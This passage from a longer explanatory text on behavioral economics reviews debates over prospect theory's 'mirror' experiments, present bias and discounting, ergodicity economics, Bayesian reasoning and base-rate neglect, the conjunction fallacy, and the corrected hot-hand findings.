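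Noise matters here because it produces the same pattern as prospect theory. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will average about $12.50, which is far too much for 10 percent of $25 ($2.50) and far too little for 90 percent of it ($22.50). In a July 2025 revision, which Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics added that noisy answers would also create the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since people who answer carelessly do so in both.

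Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach subjects, not test them. Subjects could guess as often as they liked, had to correct each mistake before moving on, and earned nothing for being right the first time. The error rate on mirrors fell by more than half over the sequence, and only 12 percent of all errors both came on the final question and fit the suspicion that subjects mistook one payment rule for the other.

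Oprea also argued that dropping the 75 percent changes little by itself. Among the error-free subjects, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from their true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task (p < 0.001). The correlation across people also remains. The effect disappears only when the critics use the median instead of the mean, and Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic because a small change in the distribution would move it.

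Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, replied that the medians for individual tasks are very stable. When he redrew the sample 150 times, the median for most mirrors never moved. The mean describes hardly anyone, since only about 3 percent of subjects valued the mirror of a 10 percent chance close to the average figure. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]* agreed that the choice between mean and median depends on the question, and restated his own. People who misprice a mirror do so in the direction prospect theory predicts three times as often as in the opposite direction.

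Most people who understood the mirrors priced them correctly, and the minority who mispriced them made lopsided errors. But the three-to-one ratio is weaker evidence for Oprea's view than he suggests, because random answers on a bounded scale would also produce lopsided errors when the true value lies near one end.

Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, accepts and welcomes this possibility. Answering carelessly because a task is tiresome is one of the shortcuts he designed the mirrors to measure. The two sides therefore differ less than they appear to. They still disagree about whether this behavior was as common in the classic experiments as in Oprea's, and the gap between 21 percent and 3 percent suggests that it wasn't.

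Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study also had a different structure, as they mostly asked people to choose between two options. Random answers to such questions pull the result towards an even split, so they cannot produce an 82 percent majority for B, or the 72 percent who preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 pounds to 5 pounds for certain. A shortcut that most people share could produce those majorities, so this argument rules out carelessness but not Oprea's general idea. Direct tests with two-option choices conflict so far. In a follow-up that Oprea cites, Vieider found that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Wu found large differences. His subjects took more chances with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the boxes were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. But only half of them took the 10 percent lottery, which is weak support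 for prospect theory's prediction that people favor long shots.

### What the mirrors would prove

Peter Wakker, a leading theorist of prospect theory, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects his conclusion. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he argues that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational or specific to risk. In 1979 they wrote that their departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the value function on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, which involve no gambling. Wakker therefore argues that if people respond to riskless amounts in the same distorted way, that supports the theory. He blames much of the confusion on a footnote in which Oprea uses "preferences" only for the ranking that would serve a person's welfare. Economists normally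 use the word for whatever people choose, so when Oprea denied that the anomalies reflect "true risk preferences", many readers thought he had refuted prospect theory.

Oprea had already said much the same in his short reply. He presented his paper as evidence for one of two old readings of the theory, that it describes the shortcuts people use rather than their considered tastes. Which reading is correct makes little difference when predicting what people will do with a list of gambles.

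The reason for her refusal matters a lot to someone advising the woman who turns down the $100 bet. If losing $100 would upset her twice as much as winning $110 would please her, she is right to refuse. If she refuses because she never worked out what the bet was worth, help with the calculation would leave her better off by her own standards. Wakker proposes estimating the distortions in people's choices and removing them to recover what people want. Oprea thinks choices reveal too little about tastes for that to work reliably. By 2026, economists were running experiments on how to tell which risky choices people could improve.

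## Choosing over time

The gambles in the last section paid out at once. People who save, study or quit smoking give up something now for something later, so a model of these decisions also has to weight outcomes by when they happen.

### Why exponential discounting keeps plans stable

In the standard model, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, a person multiplies the utility of something *t* periods away by *δ<sup>t</sup>*. The discount factor *δ* is a little below 1. If it is 0.99 a week, a pleasure next week counts for 99 percent of the same pleasure today, and one in two weeks counts for 98 percent. Economists call this exponential discounting.

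Someone who discounts this way doesn't change her plans merely because time passes. Suppose she compares a reward in four weeks with a larger one in five. The weights are *δ<sup>4</sup>* and *δ<sup>5</sup>*, and the ratio of the second to the first is *δ*. Four weeks later the weights are 1 and *δ*, and the ratio is still *δ*, so she makes the same choice. She will revise the plan if she learns something new, such as that her rent is going up.

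In 1981 Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 for waiting a month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which imply annual interest rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. An exponential discounter would apply the same rate to every delay. According to *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019), experiments on people and other animals suggest the same pattern of discounting, steep at first and then flatter, and a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential curve.

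David Laibson (1997) captured much of this with one extra number:

*U = u(c<sub>0</sub>) + β[δu(c<sub>1</sub>) + δ<sup>2</sup>u(c<sub>2</sub>) + δ<sup>3</sup>u(c<sub>3</sub>) + …]*

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is what the person consumes in period *t*. The factor *β* multiplies the weight on every period after the present, so a *β* below 1 means present bias, and economists call that version quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If *β* is 1, the formula is exponential discounting again.

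Suppose *β* = 0.8, there is no other discounting, and, for simplicity, a dollar is worth one unit of utility. A person offered $100 now or $110 in a week compares 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and takes the $100. If she is offered $100 in four weeks or $110 in five, she compares 0.8 × 100 = 80 with 88 and plans to take the $110. When the four weeks are up, the $100 is available immediately, so she takes it instead.

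Present bias also makes people put off unpleasant jobs. Suppose the woman with a month to find a flat has to spend a tedious day phoning letting agents. Doing this in the first week would lower her utility by 100 units, and the loss grows by 10 percent each week as the good flats go, to 110, then 121, then 133. If she is naive, meaning that she expects to keep to her plans, she compares 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 in the first week and decides to phone the next week. She reasons the same way in the second and third weeks, so she ends up phoning in the last week and losing 133. If she is sophisticated, meaning that she can predict her own behavior, she realizes in the first week that the job will slip to the last week if she puts it off. She therefore compares 100 with 0.8 × 133 = 106 and phones at once.

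Both versions of her have the same preferences. What separates them is whether she is right about her own future behavior.

### Gym contracts and the demand for commitment

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) used three years of records on 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, a ten-visit pass cost $100, and a monthly membership cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, which came to over $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less for the same visits without a membership. On average, they overpaid by about $600 out of roughly $1,400 in total payments.

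A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee because it makes each visit free, and so a little easier to make, but she would know roughly how often she would go. In a survey, gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, while actual attendance averaged 4.17. Members also let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling. Those on the monthly contract paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year.

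DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is overconfidence, either about future self-control or about future efficiency. The second kind needs no present bias, since a member who always expects to be less busy next month would behave much like one who overestimates their self-control. They also concede that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. The records are therefore strong evidence that members' beliefs are incorrect, but weaker evidence for any particular *β*.

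People's willingness to restrict their own future choices is a more direct sign of present bias. In the rational-agent model, nobody would want to do this because an extra option can never hurt, but Thaler's dinner guests were glad to lose the cashews. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) studied a bank in the Philippines that offered customers a savings account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. Although the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, just over a quarter of the people offered it opened one.

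Take-up is a poor measure of self-control problems, though. Naive people see no need for commitment, so low demand doesn't show that people stick to their plans, and high demand can come from confusion. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalized them for going too rarely and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, which is hard to explain by a self-control problem.

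### Present bias for money, effort and food

Laboratory experiments on present bias mostly used money, because it is easy to pay out. But a subject with savings who is offered $100 today or $110 in a week can choose the $110 and spend $100 of her own money today. If she thinks this way, her choice depends on the interest rate she can get elsewhere, so it doesn't measure how impatient she is.

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger avoided this problem by having subjects decide when to do tedious work, which they could not borrow or save. The same subjects also made choices about money. They showed very little inconsistency over money and considerably more present bias over effort.

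*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and found less present bias for money than for other rewards. After correcting for researchers' tendency to report striking results, it estimated *β* at 0.938 for money (95 percent interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards such as food.

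With *β* at 0.938, a person values $110 in a week at about $103 today, so she waits for it and the reversal in the earlier example doesn't happen. She would take the smaller amount now only if waiting brought her less than about 7 percent extra. With *β* at 0.750, she takes 100 now unless waiting brings her more than 133. The typical person in these studies is thus only slightly present-biased about money but strongly so about things she consumes.

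The figure for money has also moved closer to 1. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, a 2021 working paper covering 62 studies, the same team put it at 0.87 after correction.

Money experiments disagree partly because they differ in what counts as "now". Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, looked at 28 articles in which subjects divided a sum between an earlier and a later date. The estimates of *β* depended on how long subjects waited for the supposedly immediate payment. *How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment that tested this in Kenya with 494 people, who were paid by mobile phone. When the money arrived straight after the session, *β* was between 0.902 and 0.924. When it arrived at the end of the business day, the present bias disappeared.

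Money choices have some value as a measure. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high school students in China. The two biases were moderately correlated, and both predicted how much alcohol the students drank and how well they did at school.

### Discounting without any delay

The studies so far treat a low *β* as a fact about what people want. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Enke, Graeber and Oprea ran an experiment about time similar to Oprea's riskless lotteries, which had already set off a dispute. They asked subjects to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and a mirror of each one, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent. The computer paid the mirrors immediately, so this one was worth 50 × 0.96<sup>12</sup> = $30.64 to anybody, however patient.

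Subjects still produced the hyperbolic pattern. They undervalued sums that had shrunk once or twice and overvalued sums that had shrunk dozens of times, so they seemed very impatient at first and then less so. This decline in impatience was 86 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirrors, they got the correct *δ* of 0.96 and a *β* of 0.85. In an ordinary experiment that *β* would count as clear present bias, but present bias can't explain it here because the mirrors involved no delay.

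Other results supported the same conclusion. A separate group of 645 people rated how sure they were of each choice and faced some choices twice. When they were fully sure and answered consistently, their impatience declined with delay only a tenth as fast as in other choices. The decline became steeper when the experimenters wrote the sums and dates as arithmetic, with $40 appearing as (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12, and gave subjects 25 seconds to choose. Subjects also discounted a long wait less than they discounted its two halves combined. No set of weights on future dates can produce that result, because the discounts for the two halves would have to combine to equal the discount for the whole wait.

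Enke and colleagues found some real present bias. They compared a choice between now and some months ahead with a choice over an equally long wait that started four or six months later. Adding the same delay to both dates removes the chance of having something now without making the comparison harder. Subjects were slightly more patient about the later pair, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. This extra patience was unrelated to how unsure people were, and in the mirrors the effect went the other way.

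The objection that critics raised to Oprea's lotteries applies here too. The price lists ran from $2 to about $50, so a subject who clicks at random will average around $26, which is far too little for $50 that has shrunk once ($48) and far too much for $50 that has shrunk 84 times ($1.62). *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also predicts that if people find comparisons hard and drift towards the middle of the scale, the pattern should reverse when they state a delay instead of a sum of money. That paper treats hyperbolic discounting as something that price lists exaggerate, not as purely an error.

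The objection about careless answers does less to rescue the older view for time than it did for risk. Kahneman and Tversky could point to large majorities in simple two-way choices, which careless answers can't produce. Much of the case for hyperbolic discounting of money came from asking people to name an amount, as Thaler did, or to fill in a list, and careless answers to those questions could produce the curve. Whether the curve comes from carelessness or difficulty, it isn't a preference.

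Enke and colleagues argue that policy should reduce such errors, not accommodate them as if they were preferences. A saver who undervalues a pension because she can't work out what it will be worth needs to see the figure. If she knows the figure and spends the money anyway, she may need a locked account. Enke and colleagues suspect that similar errors distort choices about consumption, but they tested only money and food-delivery vouchers, so the finding that present bias is stronger for effort and food still stands.

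### A coin that multiplies wealth

Economists of both schools, when they combine time with risk, often treat a gamble as a single event, which a person weighs against her wealth or her reference point and then forgets. They ignore that investments usually come in sequences, and that the result of each becomes the stake for the next.

In the talk *Ergodicity Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters illustrates the difference with a game. A player starts with, say, $100 and tosses a coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. One toss leaves her with $150 or $60, an average of $105, so the average grows by 5 percent a round.

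A player starts with $100 and bets on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50 percent of her wealth on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. After two tosses she has $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a toss. After 100 tosses, average wealth is about $13,150 and median wealth is 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a few of them hold nearly all the money.

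Repeating the bet helped the person in the last section, who could lose $100 or win $200, because gains and losses that are added together tend to average out. Here the gains and losses multiply, and repeating the bet ruins almost everyone.

Mathematicians call a process ergodic if the average over many people at one moment equals the average for one person over a long time. The coin game isn't ergodic. Peters argued in *Nature Physics* in 2019 that economists had built expected utility theory on the assumption that processes like it are ergodic. He reasoned that a person who averages over everything that might happen acts as if she could pool her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes.

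He proposed that people instead choose whatever makes their own wealth grow fastest over time. This means maximizing the average dollar gain when bets add to wealth, and the average of the logarithm of wealth when bets multiply it. He suggested that a person's caution may then depend on how her wealth changes rather than on her temperament.

### The economists' reply

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answered that expected utility assumes nothing about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions, and can apply to a decision that one person faces only once. Its justification comes from axioms such as independence, which involve neither repeated play nor parallel worlds. Imagining outcomes that will never happen is a normal part of thinking ahead.

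The theory also explains why people would refuse the coin toss. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth values a toss at ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053, so she refuses it every time. Only someone who maximized expected dollars would keep playing, and economists since Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century have used curved utility functions to avoid that result. If the log-utility player can choose her stake, she risks a quarter of her wealth on each toss, and her wealth then typically grows by about 0.6 percent a round. Peters's rule gives the same stake, and gamblers have known the rule since 1956 as the Kelly criterion, as Peters acknowledges.

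Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, worked through the match for an investor who divides her wealth between stocks and a safe account. In the usual version of expected utility, the best share in stocks is

*(μ − r) / (γσ<sup>2</sup>)*

where *μ* is the expected return on stocks, *r* the safe return, *σ* the volatility of stocks and *γ* the investor's risk aversion. Logarithmic utility is the case *γ* = 1, and maximizing growth gives the same formula with *γ* fixed at 1. Suppose stocks return 7 percent with a volatility of 20 percent and the safe account pays 2 percent. Anyone who maximizes growth puts 125 percent of her wealth in stocks, borrowing the extra quarter. An investor with a *γ* of 5 puts in 25 percent. So Peters's rule gives one answer for everybody, while expected utility allows people to differ, as Doctor and colleagues note that a very large number of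 studies have found they do.

Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced so few testable predictions. That goes too far, since he grants that its portfolio formula is testable. His better argument concerns how a person should spend and save her earnings over youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can solve that problem, but a rule to maximize the growth of wealth doesn't determine how much she should spend at each stage, and following it literally would mean spending nothing.

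Doctor and colleagues also built a case in which following the growth rule would be a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000 for certain, and she ends with less than a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss large enough to make the average growth rate lower than A's. B leaves her with $10 million more than 99.9 percent of the time, yet the growth rule favors A. The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, but expected utility theory doesn't require utility to be logarithmic. Peters could fairly answer that his rule is for long sequences, and that over enough rounds B would wipe out nearly everybody. But people make many of their decisions over the short run, so the rule would need a supplement there.

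The argument continued in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) described ergodicity economics as old-fashioned growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. They held that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied in the same issue that Ford and Kay had wrongly taken ergodicity economics to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay answered that the group had misread them and that their criticism still stood.

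Toda's equations help clarify the point about uncertainty. If someone keeps all her money in the stocks above, the typical error in a forecast of her average annual growth rate falls from 20 percentage points over one year to 2 over a century. But growth compounds, so an error of 2 points a year over a century still multiplies or divides her final wealth by more than seven. Over a long horizon she can be nearly sure of her growth rate and very unsure how rich she will be. If she cares about how rich she will be, her choice of how much risk to bear still depends on her preferences.

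The eleven also cited experiments in which their theory and expected utility predict different choices. In the best known, David Meder and colleagues gave each subject about $150 and 312 choices between even-chance gambles. The gambles added or subtracted money in one session and multiplied what the subject had in another. People were more cautious when the gambles multiplied, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues objected that Meder's team had analysed each choice as if it paid out by itself, although only ten of the choices counted and subjects received only the final total. They also offered another explanation, that people are bad at judging compound growth and tend to avoid gambles they find hard to assess. This would make them more cautious in the multiplying session whatever they thought about growth rates. Showing subjects the range of final totals each choice could lead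 to would help to tell the two explanations apart, since caution caused by difficulty should then fade.

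## Judging from evidence

The experiments on risk and delay mostly told people the odds. Outside a laboratory, people have to work out the odds from what they see and hear. In the rational-agent model, they do this with a single formula.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a person gives some hypothesis *H* a probability *P(H)* and then comes across evidence *E*. Bayes' rule gives her new probability:

*P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)]*

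*P(E | H)* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *P(E | not H)* is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

The woman choosing a flat initially gave herself a 0.7 probability of sleeping through the trains. Then a neighbour complains about the night freight trains. Suppose 90 percent of neighbours would complain if the trains were loud enough to keep her awake, and 30 percent would complain even if they weren't. Her probability of sleeping falls to 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.44. The expected utility of the railway flat drops from 7.6 to 5.5, which is less than the 7 she gets from the quiet flat, so she chooses the quiet flat instead.

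The rule covers only how she revises her estimate. She has to supply the 0.7 and the two percentages herself, and if she is wrong about what makes neighbours grumble, applying the rule won't fix the mistake.

Psychologists test whether people reason this way by giving them problems that supply every number. The best known is about breast cancer screening. One percent of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers, but it also comes back positive for 9.6 percent of the women who don't have cancer. How likely is it that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

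Women with cancer and a positive result make up 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 percent of everyone screened, and healthy women with a positive result make up 0.99 × 0.096 = 9.5 percent. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5), or about 8 percent. The test is informative, since her chance was 1 percent before it. But healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so the screening produces about twelve false alarms for every cancer it finds.

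Patients and physicians both find this problem difficult, according to *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021). The typical mistake is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common the disease is. Someone who ignores the 1 percent prevalence altogether may answer 80 percent.

### Resemblance and ease of recall

Kahneman and Tversky traced base-rate neglect to a heuristic they called representativeness, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. In a 1973 experiment, they told some subjects that a set of personality sketches described people from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both sets of subjects then judged how likely each person was to be an engineer, and gave nearly the same answers. Representativeness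 would explain this result, because how much a sketch resembles a typical engineer doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the group.

One objection to this kind of test is that nobody can say what the right answer is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) granted that no single probability can be correct for everyone, because people know and believe different things, so they looked for a rule that applies whatever a person believes. The simplest is the conjunction rule, under which A and B together can't be more probable than B alone. Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy.

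Tversky and Kahneman expected people to break the conjunction rule when a heuristic favored the narrower category. One such heuristic is availability, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which also misleads Americans about gun deaths. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students were asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, so the second number should be at least as large. But "ing" words are easier to think of. When students had a minute to list words, they listed an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

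Their best-known test of representativeness describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects read eight statements about her present life, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-eight students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Eighty-five percent ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", which is reasonable because an added detail can make the typical member of a class more like her. But the detail also reduces the number of people who fit the description, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When other subjects ranked the statements by probability, 80 to 90 percent still put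 "feminist bank teller" higher.

Training in statistics didn't stop people from judging a combination of two statements more probable than one of the statements alone. Tversky and Kahneman compared undergraduates with no background in statistics, graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school. They used two personality sketches and two designs. In one design, people saw the combination alongside its parts, and in the other, separate groups saw the combination and the parts. The combination got the better average rank in all 12 comparisons.

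### What subjects took "probable" to mean

The early behavioral economists adopted these results along with the simplifying assumption that the experimenter decides what a question means, and that anyone who understands it differently counts as having made an error.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist known for arguing that simple rules can outdo elaborate calculation, has been the most persistent critic of this practice. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that a subject can get the approved answer from the words "probable" and "and" alone, without reading about Linda. But people normally assume that what someone tells them is relevant, and the description of Linda is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. A cooperative reader therefore looks for a meaning that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible" or "credible", which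 dictionaries also list. In that sense, her being a feminist bank teller is a more credible ending to the story than her being a bank teller.

In a test of how people read the word "probability", 18 students at the University of Munich did the problem, and 15 of them broke the rule. Each student then explained the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This supports the objection, but the sample is small. The students also explained the word after they had ranked the statements, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

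Asking about frequencies gives better evidence. When experimenters ask how many women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, few people break the conjunction rule by giving a higher number for the second group. Tversky and Kahneman had found this themselves and thought the wording helped people see that one group is contained in the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it mainly makes clear what the question means.

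The original paper contains a similar contrast. In one group of Stanford students, 68 percent thought a weight of 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of female students there than a weight over 135. But in another group, 78 percent said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125. So people who judge by resemblance in one task can reason well about numbers when the question is about numbers.

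Misreading can't account for everything, though. Some readers might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their ranking breaks no rule. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment on forecasters that avoids this problem. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate. Neither group saw the other's statement, so the first had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman also found the fallacy in choices among bets, where the payoff depends on what happens, whatever the bettor takes "probable" to mean. The 80 to 90 percent figure for Linda probably combines real errors with many reasonable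 misunderstandings, and so overstates how common the error is.

### The same facts in another form

Nobody disputes what the screening problem means, so it shows the error more clearly. The figures can also be stated as what Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

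This version is easier partly because it needs less arithmetic. The 95 is a count of the healthy women in this population who test positive, so it already reflects how rare cancer is. Someone who hears "9.6 percent" has to multiply it by 99 percent to account for that rarity.

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues gave a similar problem to doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test gives false alarms for 5 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2 percent, and fewer than one in five got it right. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) reports that when the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby restated the problem in frequencies, 56 percent of their participants answered correctly. The two studies had different participants, so their results are only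 roughly comparable.

Even in this form, many people fail. In their 2018 paper "Why can only 24% solve Bayesian reasoning problems in natural frequencies", Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss blamed part of the failure on people who turn the counts back into percentages. Researchers also disagree about why the format helps at all. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) describes two main theories. One is that people do better because they can see how the groups fit inside one another, and the other is that the human mind evolved to reason about things it can count. In any format, people's performance depends on how much mental capacity they have free. Several studies found that pictures of the groups worked no better than text.

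Another way to help is to explain the false alarms. In the usual problem, 9.6 percent of healthy women test positive for no stated reason. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) told people that harmless cysts can cause a positive result, and this reduced base-rate neglect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) suggests that people do badly on some standard problems because the problems give them no coherent causal story. Once the problem mentions cysts, a positive result has two possible causes, and readers naturally ask which is more common, as they should have done in the original problem.

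These results are evidence against the simple forms of both approaches. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in every version, so the wording would not affect a person who followed it. If people judged only by resemblance, they would not do so much better when the same facts are presented as counts.

Errors of judgment mostly persist at higher stakes, contrary to what some economists expected. Ambuehl and colleagues report that these biases survive when experimenters raise the stakes by orders of magnitude, though they sometimes shrink slightly. Larger rewards make people try harder, but they don't teach anyone how to combine a base rate with a false-alarm rate. This is good evidence against the objection that subjects weren't trying. It is weaker evidence against Hertwig and Gigerenzer's argument that subjects take "probable" to mean "plausible", because a larger reward wouldn't change how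 they understand the word.

### The hot hand as an illusion

Basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this in 1985, and for about thirty years the hot hand was the favorite example of a mistaken belief about evidence.

Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1971 that people believe in a "law of small numbers", expecting even a short sequence to look like the long-run average. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will then expect tails after several heads, which is the gambler's fallacy. The same belief might also mislead someone watching a basketball player, who doesn't know whether the shots are random. A run of hits looks too orderly to be chance, so she decides that the player is hot.

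When the researchers surveyed 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots, the fans expected the player to make 61 percent of shots after a hit and 42 percent after a miss. The researchers then looked for such a difference in professional games and free throws. Because a player who is doing well in a game may attract closer defenders or try harder shots, they relied mainly on a controlled experiment with 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's teams. For each player, they found a distance from which the player made about half the shots. Most players then took 100 shots from that distance, changing position after each one.

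On average, the players made 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses. The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and economists later used it to explain how investors misread the performance of funds and shares.

### Three flips of a coin

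The test assumed that a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved this assumption false.

Flip a fair coin three times. Whenever a head comes up, write down the result of the next flip, and at the end work out what share of the results on the paper are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

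| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | no share |
| TTH | none | no share |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share across the six sequences that have one is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42 percent, although the coin is fair.

Earlier flips don't affect later ones, as the table shows. Across all the sequences, four of the eight recorded results are heads. The bias comes from calculating the share of heads in each sequence and then averaging those shares. HHH contributes two heads but counts only once in the average, the same as HTT, which contributes one tail. Heads that follow heads tend to be concentrated in a few sequences, so averaging by sequence gives them too little weight.

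The general proof uses Bayes' rule. Take any sequence of flips and pick at random one of those that follow a head. If the flip you picked is itself a head, the flip after it also follows a head, so there was one more flip you might have picked instead. If it is a tail, there was less competition. Any particular flip is thus more likely to be your pick when it is a tail, and so the fact that you picked it is evidence that it is a tail. (The last flip in the sequence is the exception, because nothing comes after it.)

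The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is about 35 percent. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a bet that exploits this. A coin is flipped four times, and a ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips after a head are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. The bet is replayed if exactly half are heads or if no flip follows a head. The ticket seems to be worth $5, but its expected value is $4.

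### The re-analysis

The 1985 researchers calculated the share of shots each player made after three hits and after three misses, then averaged across players. For someone who takes 100 shots with a 50% chance of making each one, the expected share after three hits is 8 percentage points lower than after three misses. The players' actual share was slightly higher after three hits, so they did much better after hits, relative to misses, than would be expected by chance.

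Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's gap for that player's accuracy and number of shots, which raised the average from +3 percentage points to +13, with a standard error of 4.7. One player never made three shots in a row. Of the other 25, 19 did better after hits. For comparison, the median three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points behind the best.

The bias had also affected the replications. One tested Olympic players who took only 40 shots each and found a gap of −2 points. With so few shots, the bias alone produces an expected gap of −20, so the corrected figure is about +18. In 28 years of the NBA's three-point contest, the corrected average gap among 33 players was +8.

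Nearly all the researchers and students Miller and Sanjurjo talked to believed that, in a short run of coin flips, the share of heads after a head should on average equal the coin's true probability of heads. The experts had made an error of statistical intuition while diagnosing one in basketball fans. The discovery may also help explain the gambler's fallacy. Someone who watches many short runs of a fair coin and gives each run's share equal weight, however many flips it is based on, will see fewer heads than tails after a head.

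### What is still in dispute

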